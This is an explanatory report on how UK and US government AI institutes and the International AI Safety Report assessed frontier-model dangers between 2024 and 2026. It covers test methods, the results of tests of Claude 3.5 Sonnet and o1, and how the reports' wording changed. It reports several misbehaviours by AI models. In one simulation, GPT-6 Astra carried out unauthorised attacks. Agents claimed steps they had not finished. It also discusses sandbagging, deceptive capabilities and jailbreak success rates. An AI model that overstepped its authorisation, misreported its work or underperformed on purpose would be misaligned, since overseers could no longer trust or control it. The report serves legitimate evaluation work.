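# How governments and international experts have judged the dangers of frontier AI models, 2024–2026

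## Who assesses frontier AI models for governments, and what can an assessment establish?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities and report the results in a document called a system card. Governments have also wanted assessments from people who do not sell the models, and since late 2023 three bodies have provided them publicly. They mainly assess four things: help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, the chance that AI systems escape human control, and the strength of safeguards against misuse.

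Two of the three bodies run their own tests. One is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the other is a small centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The third, the panel behind the International AI Safety Report, reviews published research and runs no tests.

### The three bodies

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and its home page describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave its jobs as testing advanced models before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments,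 companies, academics and the public. It had two dozen researchers at the time. It also wrote that it is "not a regulator", that it provides a "secondary check", and that it is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a model.

UK AISI therefore depends on the developers' consent. At Bletchley the leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models, and the UK government has since signed memoranda with several of them. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Adam Beaumont, the institute's director, attributes the companies' continued cooperation to the quality of its tests. The testers reach a model through an API, which lets software send requests to it. They sometimes get access before the public does, and the version they test sometimes has different safeguards from the public one. The institute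 cannot test every model, so in 2024 it chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

The British government funds the institute. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

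The US institute is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), that is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, and the US institute lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

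The centre had no basis in statute in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to put it into law. The bill would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

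The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is broader than the British one in some ways and narrower in others. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign models, including possible hidden backdoors in them, and represents US interests abroad against what the mandate terms burdensome regulation of American technology, so the same office tests American products and argues for them overseas. It can assess some foreign models without anyone's permission because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company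 Z.ai released in June 2026 and CAISI then assessed.

Other US agencies also judge models, mostly out of public view. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models fall under the scheme, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects to the scheme being voluntary, and in November 2026 he introduced a bill that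 would require developers to submit covered models for review before release.

The International AI Safety Report also goes back to the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 30 countries back it. The report draws on public research, including work by the two institutes and by the developers, so it doesn't require access to unreleased models. This gives it a much broader base than any single round of tests. But when the report cites a UK AISI experiment, the citation adds no independent evidence for the result.

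### The kinds of test

Most of the tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, whether or not it would do so in normal use. The cheapest kind is a set of questions. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used one private set in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on matters such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates answered the same questions to provide a baseline. Testers use private questions because public ones may be in a model's training data. The US centre has done the same. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote with the centre and kept private.

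Thousands of free-text answers are too many for experts to mark, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another language model as the marker and checks a sample against human markers. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 post, reported that the automated marker almost never passed an answer that people had failed, but was less reliable on partly correct answers. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the marker and the humans reached 0.52, while the humans reached 0.8 among themselves. A small difference between two models' scores can therefore come from the marking.

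Agent tasks test whether a model can act to achieve a goal. Testers set the goal and give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run code, edit files or browse the web. They grade difficulty by how long a human expert would need. In 2024, a short task, such as repairing a fault on a computer, would take a person less than an hour, and a long one could take up to 20 hours.

In cyber security, the basic agent task is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a larger version in which the model must carry out a sequence of steps on a simulated computer network. One of UK AISI's ranges has nine flags, which together make up a single multi-step attack. A range is closer to a real intrusion than an isolated challenge is, because a model that is good at each step may still fail to link them together.

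In expert red-teaming, specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards as an attacker would. Much of this work involves searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. UK AISI reports how many hours of work an expert needed to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. A long time suggests stronger safeguards, but it also depends on the testers' skill and patience, and a more skilled team might have needed less.

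Human uplift trials are the most expensive of these tests and the closest to the question governments care about. Testers randomly split volunteers into a group with an AI model and a group with only the internet, give both the same task, and compare the results. Because of this comparison, uplift here means the help a model gives beyond other available tools. FedScoop instead describes it as help beyond what a person already knows, a lower standard that a search engine would also meet.

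The figures from such trials are also easy to misread. In one UK AISI study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean the model group succeeded 4.7 times as often. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), the model group's rate would be 54%. The task was also to write the protocol, which is easier than carrying it out.

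A propensity evaluation examines what a model tends to do when it could act against its instructions. Testers may search the records of old test runs for signs that a model held back on purpose, or build a simulation with a tempting forbidden option and count how often the model takes it. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test using such a simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers.

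### From a test score to a risk verdict

A risk verdict is a judgement of how likely and how severe real harm is, and a score on any of these tests is only a starting point for it. For deliberate misuse, the assessor also has to ask whether the safeguards stop people who seek harmful help, how many such people there are, how capable they are, and what else could stop them, such as the need for materials, money and practical skill, or the police. For a model that acts on its own, the assessor considers the model's propensities instead of human attackers. For example, a model that can copy itself to another computer poses little danger if it never tries, but more if it occasionally tries across millions of sessions.

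Two hypothetical models show how much the later steps can matter. All the numbers are invented.

Model A answers 80% of a hard set of questions about toxic chemicals, well above the experts' score. Suppose that 200 people a year seriously want to make such a chemical as a weapon, that safeguards stop 99 out of 100 of them, and that one in 20 of the rest can get the ingredients and a laboratory. Suppose too that the model raises such a person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The number of extra attacks a year is then

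200 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002,

or one in 500 years. The capability score is high and the risk verdict is low.

Model B also scores 80%, this time on breaking into computer systems. Its developer has released the weights, so users can strip out the safeguards, and the only equipment an attacker needs is a laptop. With the same 200 people and the same gain of two percentage points, the sum becomes

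200 × 1 × 1 × 0.02 = 4

extra successful attacks a year, two thousand times as many. Nobody who saw only the two scores of 80% could have told the models apart.

The arithmetic still leaves out severity. A government might tolerate one extra attack in 500 years if the attack is a local poisoning, but not if it is the release of a pathogen that could start a pandemic, even though the figure is 0.002 a year in both cases. The result is also no more reliable than its weakest estimate, and the estimates vary greatly in quality. UK AISI can measure the capability and how hard its own experts find it to defeat the safeguards. Estimating the number of would-be attackers and the obstacles they face requires people with other sources. This is one reason the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends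 report factsheet* (2025) describes.

Test scores can overstate or understate a model's danger. They may overstate it because laboratory tasks leave out cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting the pieces together. The AI Security Institute also cautions that a successful jailbreak does not show whether the model's answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Scores may understate the danger because testers limit the model's computing time and often cannot retrain it for the task, as a determined attacker with an open-weight model could. When testers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, without changing the model itself, its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

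Developers use a different tool, the capability threshold. This is a level of ability, set in advance in a company's safety framework, that triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has levels named "High" and "Critical". UK AISI also tests models against the companies' thresholds. Crossing a threshold does not establish that a model is dangerous to the public. Model A might well be over its developer's threshold for chemistry, and its safeguards would be there for that reason. Staying under a threshold does not establish that a model is safe either, because the company chose where to set it.

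### Why UK AISI does not certify models as safe

In February 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe.'" Three months later, it ended its first technical results by saying that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". It explained that a model may behave differently with users than in a test, since users may do things with it that no tester thought of. By the institute's account, neither a good nor a bad test result establishes whether a model is safe.

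The later publications take the same position in different words. The Trends Report says that the institute's tests do not capture everything that determines a capability's effect in the world, and that the results are a snapshot. It also says that the institute looked for models that underperform on purpose and found none, but that a model might be doing so in ways its monitors could not detect. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was less careful. It said that "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour", which a reader could mistake for the assurance that the institute declines to give.

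Government assessors have become more willing to name the models they test. The May 2024 post identified five models only by colour. By November of that year, the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart had published a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The published results of the 2026 GPT-6 Astra test went further by comparing named products, and showed that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This finding describes the model's behaviour in a simulation and does not address whether OpenAI should sell it.

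### How UK AISI made the Frontier AI Trends Report

The Trends Report is the institute's broadest publication and supplies many of the figures in the debate over these dangers. It draws on two years of testing, starting in November 2023, of more than 30 large language models. These were released between 2022 and October 2025, mostly by frontier companies, with some open models included for comparison. The report covers biology, chemistry, cyber security, self-replication, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence. It uses outside data to estimate the lag between open and closed models.

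Unless a chart is marked otherwise, each model attempted each task 10 times. The testers calculated the success rate on each task, then averaged these rates across tasks. For the margin of error, they divided the standard deviation of the task results by the square root of the number of tasks. This assumes the tasks are independent. If several tasks call on the same skill, the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars.

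Many charts give scores relative to human experts, and these are easy to misread. The experts averaged 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above the expert baseline gets about 61% of them right.

The charts mostly trace the best result so far, so those lines can never fall, and they show the performance of the leading model of the day rather than the typical one. Each model is plotted at its first release date, but for some models from before 2025 the authors tested a later and possibly improved version. This raises the early points and makes progress look slower than it was, as the authors acknowledge.

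The report also includes the caution that it "should not be read as a forecast", and its charts cover only the models tested. But the introduction describes it as plausible that the trend will lead within years to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most mental work. No calculation supports that remark, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

The institute's most consequential choice was to pool the results without naming the companies, because it wanted to show trends rather than rank them. One leading system withstood expert attack about 40 times longer than another, but a customer or minister cannot tell from the report which company made which. The institute also withheld the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

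## What did the first government tests conclude in 2024?

Government testers published three sets of results in 2024. In May, UK AISI reported on five publicly available models. In November and December, it and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Across the three exercises, the models solved many of the easier hacking and programming tasks and failed most of the hard ones. Their answers to science questions ranged from well below expert level to slightly above it. Whenever the testers attacked a model's safeguards, they got past them. The institutes did not say how dangerous any of the models was.

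### May 2024: five unnamed models

UK AISI ran these tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). By then it had tested one unreleased model but had published nothing about the results.

The AI Security Institute asked the models more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. They covered textbook biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the use of laboratory robots and outsourced laboratories. Some imitated questions from novices, which often contain a misconception that the model has to notice. Others imitated questions from specialists who want to speed up their work. Human experts answered the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each.

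Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The model labelled Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker overall. Purple did better than the experts at suggesting experiments in advanced biology. Models did worse than the experts at writing code for laboratory robots, where they sometimes called functions that do not exist. The institute concluded that people could use the models to obtain expert-level knowledge, but it had not yet tested whether that knowledge helps anyone do laboratory work. The comparison with humans was also limited because only two experts answered each textbook question.

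The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, and models had three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of 83 challenges aimed at high-school students. On 12 challenges aimed at university students, models could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Models had comparable scores on ten private challenges that the testers wrote, so it is unlikely that they were just repeating solutions from their training data.

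Three models also attempted agent tasks. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, though some reached intermediate milestones. The models started the long tasks with good plans, but they didn't test their work enough or correct early mistakes. They sometimes reported finishing a step they had not finished.

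The safeguard results were the clearest. When the testers asked four of the models harmful questions directly, the models mostly refused, although Green answered up to 28% of the private set. When the testers then used simple attacks, such as pasting the question into a prepared template, every model complied with almost every question within five tries.

A jailbreak matters less if it also makes the model's answers worse, so the testers tried the same attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects. They found no substantial drop in accuracy. This suggests that the answers to the harmful questions could have been correct too, but the testers had no answer key for those questions and did not check the answers directly.

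### November 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and some of that work was not public. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's statement that UK AISI tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its results to the US institute. In November, the two institutes published the results of parallel tests for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

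Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October under the same name as the June version. US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published them four weeks after it, on 19 November, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the upgraded model with the original Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, OpenAI's o1-preview.

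US AISI's cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%).

UK AISI used 47 challenges, graded by the skill they require. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. (The institute's later Trends Report used "apprentice" for less than one year of experience.) The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert challenges, the original Sonnet 82% and GPT-4o 52%. At apprentice level, the three models solved 36%, 29% and 0%, respectively.

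The British testers also tested whether some human help would get the model through tasks it had failed alone. One task required exploiting three separate weaknesses. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, the model consistently found two of them, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, which was the core of the task. On another task, the testers supplied the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code, but the model still failed to write a working attack.

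US AISI tested the models on AI development using nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matches the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. The best reference model, the original Sonnet, averaged 48% according to the published summary and 46% according to the results table in the technical report. The testers found no statistically significant improvement over the original.

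US AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet's biology skills with five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. The model did significantly worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored well below the experts without tools, but slightly above them when it could write and run code with standard bioinformatics packages. The experts had also used software for these questions, so the result with tools is the fairer comparison. Tools made no clear difference on the cloning questions.

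LAB-Bench covers ordinary research and has no questions about weapons. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but withheld the findings, and the joint summary says only that the institute was not publishing them "at this time". Readers therefore had to judge the danger of biological misuse from one institute's results on general laboratory skills.

Both institutes also attacked the safeguards. UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had developed against the original Sonnet, without adapting it. The upgraded model complied with 78% of one set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 98% within five attempts. The attack lowered its score on a difficult science test only from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the testers ran the model as an agent, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. US AISI got similar results with four jailbreaks, each of which produced detailed, helpful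 answers at least half the time. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious queries.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drew a stronger conclusion in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, writing that the biology and safeguard results both "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety". The safeguard results give some support for that, but the biology results give much less, because the model beat the experts on only one of the five question sets, by a small margin, and in a multiple-choice test.

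### December 2024: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and released it on 5 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that the two institutes had tested a version of the model. The institutes published their results on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They did not report on safeguards this time, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. The models they compared o1 with now included the upgraded Sonnet.

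On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while the best reference model solved 35%. It solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It was consistent on only one of those three, which it solved in all ten attempts. It solved another in three of ten attempts and the last in one of ten (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

On the British apprentice-level tasks, o1 scored 36% and the best reference model 46%, according to the published summary. In AI development, o1 scored 48%, against 49% for the best reference model. It scored 50% in software engineering, against 67% for the upgraded Sonnet, and 57% in general reasoning, against 58% for o1-preview. Overall, the institutes found that o1 was largely on par with the reference models, except in cryptography.

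However, the early version of o1 was bad at using tools and made errors when calling them and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they cautioned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher on many of the tests. UK AISI added that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

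o1 performed unevenly across the general reasoning tasks, which its average score does not show. On tasks that require an agent to get answers from tools that may be faulty, and to notice when they are, o1 succeeded in 24% of its attempts and o1-preview in 73%. The testers did not establish how much of o1's low score came from the faults in the early version. But o1 beat all the reference models on questions that required web browsing and several steps of reasoning, at each of three levels of difficulty.

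In biology, o1 was also roughly level with the best reference models. With tools, it approached the human experts on sequence questions. On cloning questions, it reached their level when the testers ran it 20 times and took its most frequent answer. US AISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions without the multiple-choice options, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 instead of 379. US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how these abilities translate into real-world risk. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

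### Comparing models instead of rating danger

Anthropic and OpenAI assign their models levels under their own safety frameworks, but the institutes did not assign a level to either model. In both technical reports, they repeated UK AISI's earlier caution that test results do not show whether a system is safe. UK AISI's judgement of Sonnet's safeguards came closest to an absolute verdict, but it covered only how well the safeguards worked, not how much harm would follow if they failed.

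The institutes compared new models with reference models, some of which had been public for months. If a new model is no more capable than the public ones, releasing it probably gives attackers little that they couldn't already get. A government can learn this without first working out how dangerous the older models are, which is much harder.

Comparing a new model with older ones is reassuring only if the older models are acceptably safe, which the institutes did not test. Small improvements can also add up to a large one while each new model looks much like its predecessor. The result also depends on which model is used for comparison. At apprentice level, the upgraded Sonnet solved one more task than the original Sonnet, but five more than GPT-4o.

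The testers' software can also favour some models. For the November tests, the institutes tuned their agents to work particularly well with the two Sonnets, to avoid missing a jump in the new model's abilities. This may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. Most of the headline results were comparisons, but the institutes warned that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

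### Why did the best reference model score 46% in December?

The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in November. The December technical report lists its score as 46%, the highest among the reference models and a rise of ten percentage points in a month.

The two percentages come from very few tasks. Sonnet solved five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) in November and six of 13 (46%) in December. Dropping one task that Sonnet had failed would have raised its score only to 38%, so either it solved a task it had failed before or the testers moved tasks between levels. They did not explain the change.

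Several differences in the set-up could have contributed. The November test used a pre-release version of Sonnet, and the December test used the public one. The testers had also fixed faults in their agent software and changed a prompt that had led agents to submit correct answers in the wrong format. Chance also plays a part. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task at each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Such a task would count as solved in only about two out of three test runs, even if nothing else changed.

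Scores on other tests also moved between the two reports:

| Model and test | November | December |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet, UK apprentice tasks | 36% | 46% |
| Upgraded Sonnet, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Sonnet, UK software engineering | 66% | 67% |
| Upgraded Sonnet, MLAgentBench | 57% | 49% |
| Original Sonnet, MLAgentBench | 46% | 30% |

The original Sonnet is the most informative case because both reports identify the same public version, yet its MLAgentBench score fell 16 points between November and December. US AISI had changed the test's rules. In November an agent could send 60 messages, with a time limit only on each use of a tool, while in December it could send 100 messages but could use tools for no more than two hours in total. The December average also leaves out one of the nine tasks, on predicting house prices, without explanation. That omission does not account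 for the fall, since the original Sonnet's November average without the same task is 44%.

The December report gives two different scores for o1 on the 13 apprentice tasks. The chapter of UK results gives 36%, which is impossible, since four successes would be 31% and five would be 38%. The overview of the cyber tests gives 46%, or six tasks, which would tie o1 with Sonnet. The 36% may be a slip, because it is also o1's score on the apprentice tasks that involve finding vulnerabilities. The institutes used the 36% in their public summary, so its readers would think o1 had done worse than Sonnet when the two may have tied.

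A ten-point gap on this test is therefore almost no evidence of which model is better at hacking. With 13 or 14 tasks, each one is worth about seven points, and the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, is about 13 or 14 points. That figure reflects only chance in which tasks the testers chose. As the institutes noted in December, it does not include the effect of a different agent design. The November lead of 36% over 29% was a difference of one task and is no stronger as evidence. Some of the larger gaps are harder to dismiss. For example, on the 29 non-expert tasks in November, the upgraded Sonnet solved 26 and GPT-4o solved 15.

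## How has the International AI Safety Report described the danger from one edition to the next?

The International AI Safety Report surveys the published research on general-purpose AI as a whole, unlike the 2024 tests, which covered seven models. It has come out in five instalments: an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two short Key Updates in October and November 2025, and the second full report, which AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced on 3 February 2026.

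In 2024 the International AI Safety Report found little evidence that models gave attackers much help with biological weapons or sophisticated cyber attacks. By 2026 it had found strong evidence that real attackers use AI, and it considered it uncertain how much models add to the danger from weapons. It still concluded that current systems are not capable of causing a loss of control.

### How the writers work

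As chair, Yoshua Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes a writing team of more than 30 people, largely from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A complete draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

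Governments nominate the panel members, but the panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers have full discretion over the text. The British government is still closely involved. UK AISI and Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, staff the secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright.

The United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, is the only country to have dropped off the list of those nominating members to the panel. For the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members. The American member was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. For the second full report, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD did so, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The other 29 countries are the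 same on both lists.

Companies have become more involved in the report. In 2024 Bengio kept their representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, though the writers still cited company research. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition. By 2026 the report had reviewers from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. The interim report left policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Its conclusion departed somewhat from this rule by citing "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, but this was advice about diplomacy and research, and the report proposed no laws. The second report's chapters set out trade-offs instead. On loss of control, for example, Bengio and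 colleagues write that keeping AI out of critical systems may reduce its benefits, while letting it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail.

Because of the rule, the report covers engineering in more depth than institutions. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the January 2025 edition, criticises that edition's chapter on reducing risk for dealing mainly with technical methods, which are not usually meant to address the context in which people use a system. A reliable system can still be unsafe in the wrong setting. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel, had raised a similar complaint in 2024, when he asked for future editions to cover regulation and human rights assessments.

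The second report has a section on how society can absorb AI-related shocks, which partly answers this criticism. But it concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the first report's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Some of the difference in tone between the two full reports may therefore come from this narrower choice of subjects.

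### The wording on weapons, cyber attacks and control

The table compares the earliest wording with the latest. The middle column shows what was listed in 2026 as new since the first full report of January 2025, which helps date the changes.

| Question | Interim report, May 2024 | New since January 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues | Second report, February 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
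| Do models help with biological or chemical weapons? | Biological: "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk". The writers did not assess chemical weapons. | "some AI companies implemented additional risk mitigations for their new models" | They "can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons" | Changed judgement, partly on new evidence |
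| Do models help with cyber attacks? | "no substantial evidence yet suggesting that general-purpose AI can automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks" | "evidence of actors using AI to conduct real-world attacks has emerged" | "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | New evidence |
| Could current systems escape control? | "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | "growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Change of emphasis |

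The first row makes the change on weapons look larger than it was, because it compares a 2024 sentence about risk with a 2026 sentence about information. The 2024 edition already said that advanced models could provide laboratory protocols and help troubleshoot experiments, but it stressed that much of this information was also on the internet. It had only a few studies comparing models with the internet to draw on. Their results were mixed, and none tested practical laboratory work.

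By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had more evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In another, models with their safeguards removed helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers use such tasks because laws and treaties limit what they can test. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues point out that they were small and quickly became outdated. In 2024, experts agreed that models able to interpret images and video would be better at real-time help in the laboratory, but nobody had tested this. According to the 2026 report, models can already give such help.

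The International AI Safety Report's judgement of biological risk changed along with the evidence. The 2024 edition concluded that general-purpose models "do not present a clear current threat" in biology, while the 2026 edition described "substantial uncertainty" about how much models increase the risk. The 2026 edition did not conclude that the risk is high. A novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures, which some experts consider significant barriers.

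The cyber row also compares slightly different things, because the 2024 sentence is about automation and the 2026 sentence is about use. On automation alone, the change is smaller but still clear. Models in 2024 could solve basic challenges and break into a badly protected website, but could not carry out multi-step attacks. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only for critical decisions. Even so, the International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet carry out whole attacks on their own.

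The evidence that attackers use AI comes largely from companies that sell the models or security services. These companies see the misuse directly, but outsiders can't easily check what they report. Bengio and colleagues decline to say that AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because an increase in recorded attacks could come from better detection.

The executive summary states one of its cyber figures less carefully. It reports that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" in a competition held by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the chapter on cyber attacks, the organisers had planted those vulnerabilities in the software themselves. The agent also found some accidental flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed, so the result, though impressive, does not mean that AI can find three-quarters of the flaws in ordinary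 software. The chapter also describes a system that finished in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

The two Key Updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025* came out between the full reports. In his foreword to the October update, four months before the second report, Bengio (2025) attributed the recent gains to training methods that let models reason step by step and work alone for longer. He wrote that the same gains also bring "new challenges" in biology, cyber security and overseeing AI systems. The November update (Bengio, 2025) dealt with safeguards and risk management. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, but it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

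### Help that developers could not rule out

In the executive summary of the second report, Bengio and colleagues write that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. This means that the developers' tests did not settle whether the models could help.

Readers can learn little from the wording alone. For example, a hypothetical trial might find that a model raises novices' success rate by five percentage points, with a margin of error of 15 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20. A writer could correctly report either that there is no clear evidence of help or that the trial cannot rule out substantial help.

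The first of these resembles the wording of 2024, and the second resembles the developers' position in 2025. So the difference between the editions is partly a shift in the burden of proof. The 2024 edition looked for evidence that models were dangerous and did not find it, while in 2025 the developers looked for evidence that their models were not dangerous and did not find that either. The second approach is easier to defend for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people, because wrongly judging a model safe would do far more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous. But it does not estimate how likely a model is to help someone with such a weapon.

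The summary also merges decisions that the companies made for different reasons, which the chapter on weapons keeps apart:

- OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" capability to GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that they were needed.
- Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not establish that the model had reached the company's threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out that further tests would.
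- Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk.

The phrase "could not exclude" fits the first two cases better than the third. The report also words the worry in two ways. The list of key developments describes it as a worry that models could "meaningfully" help novices, but the executive summary omits "meaningfully", so even trivial help would make its sentence true.

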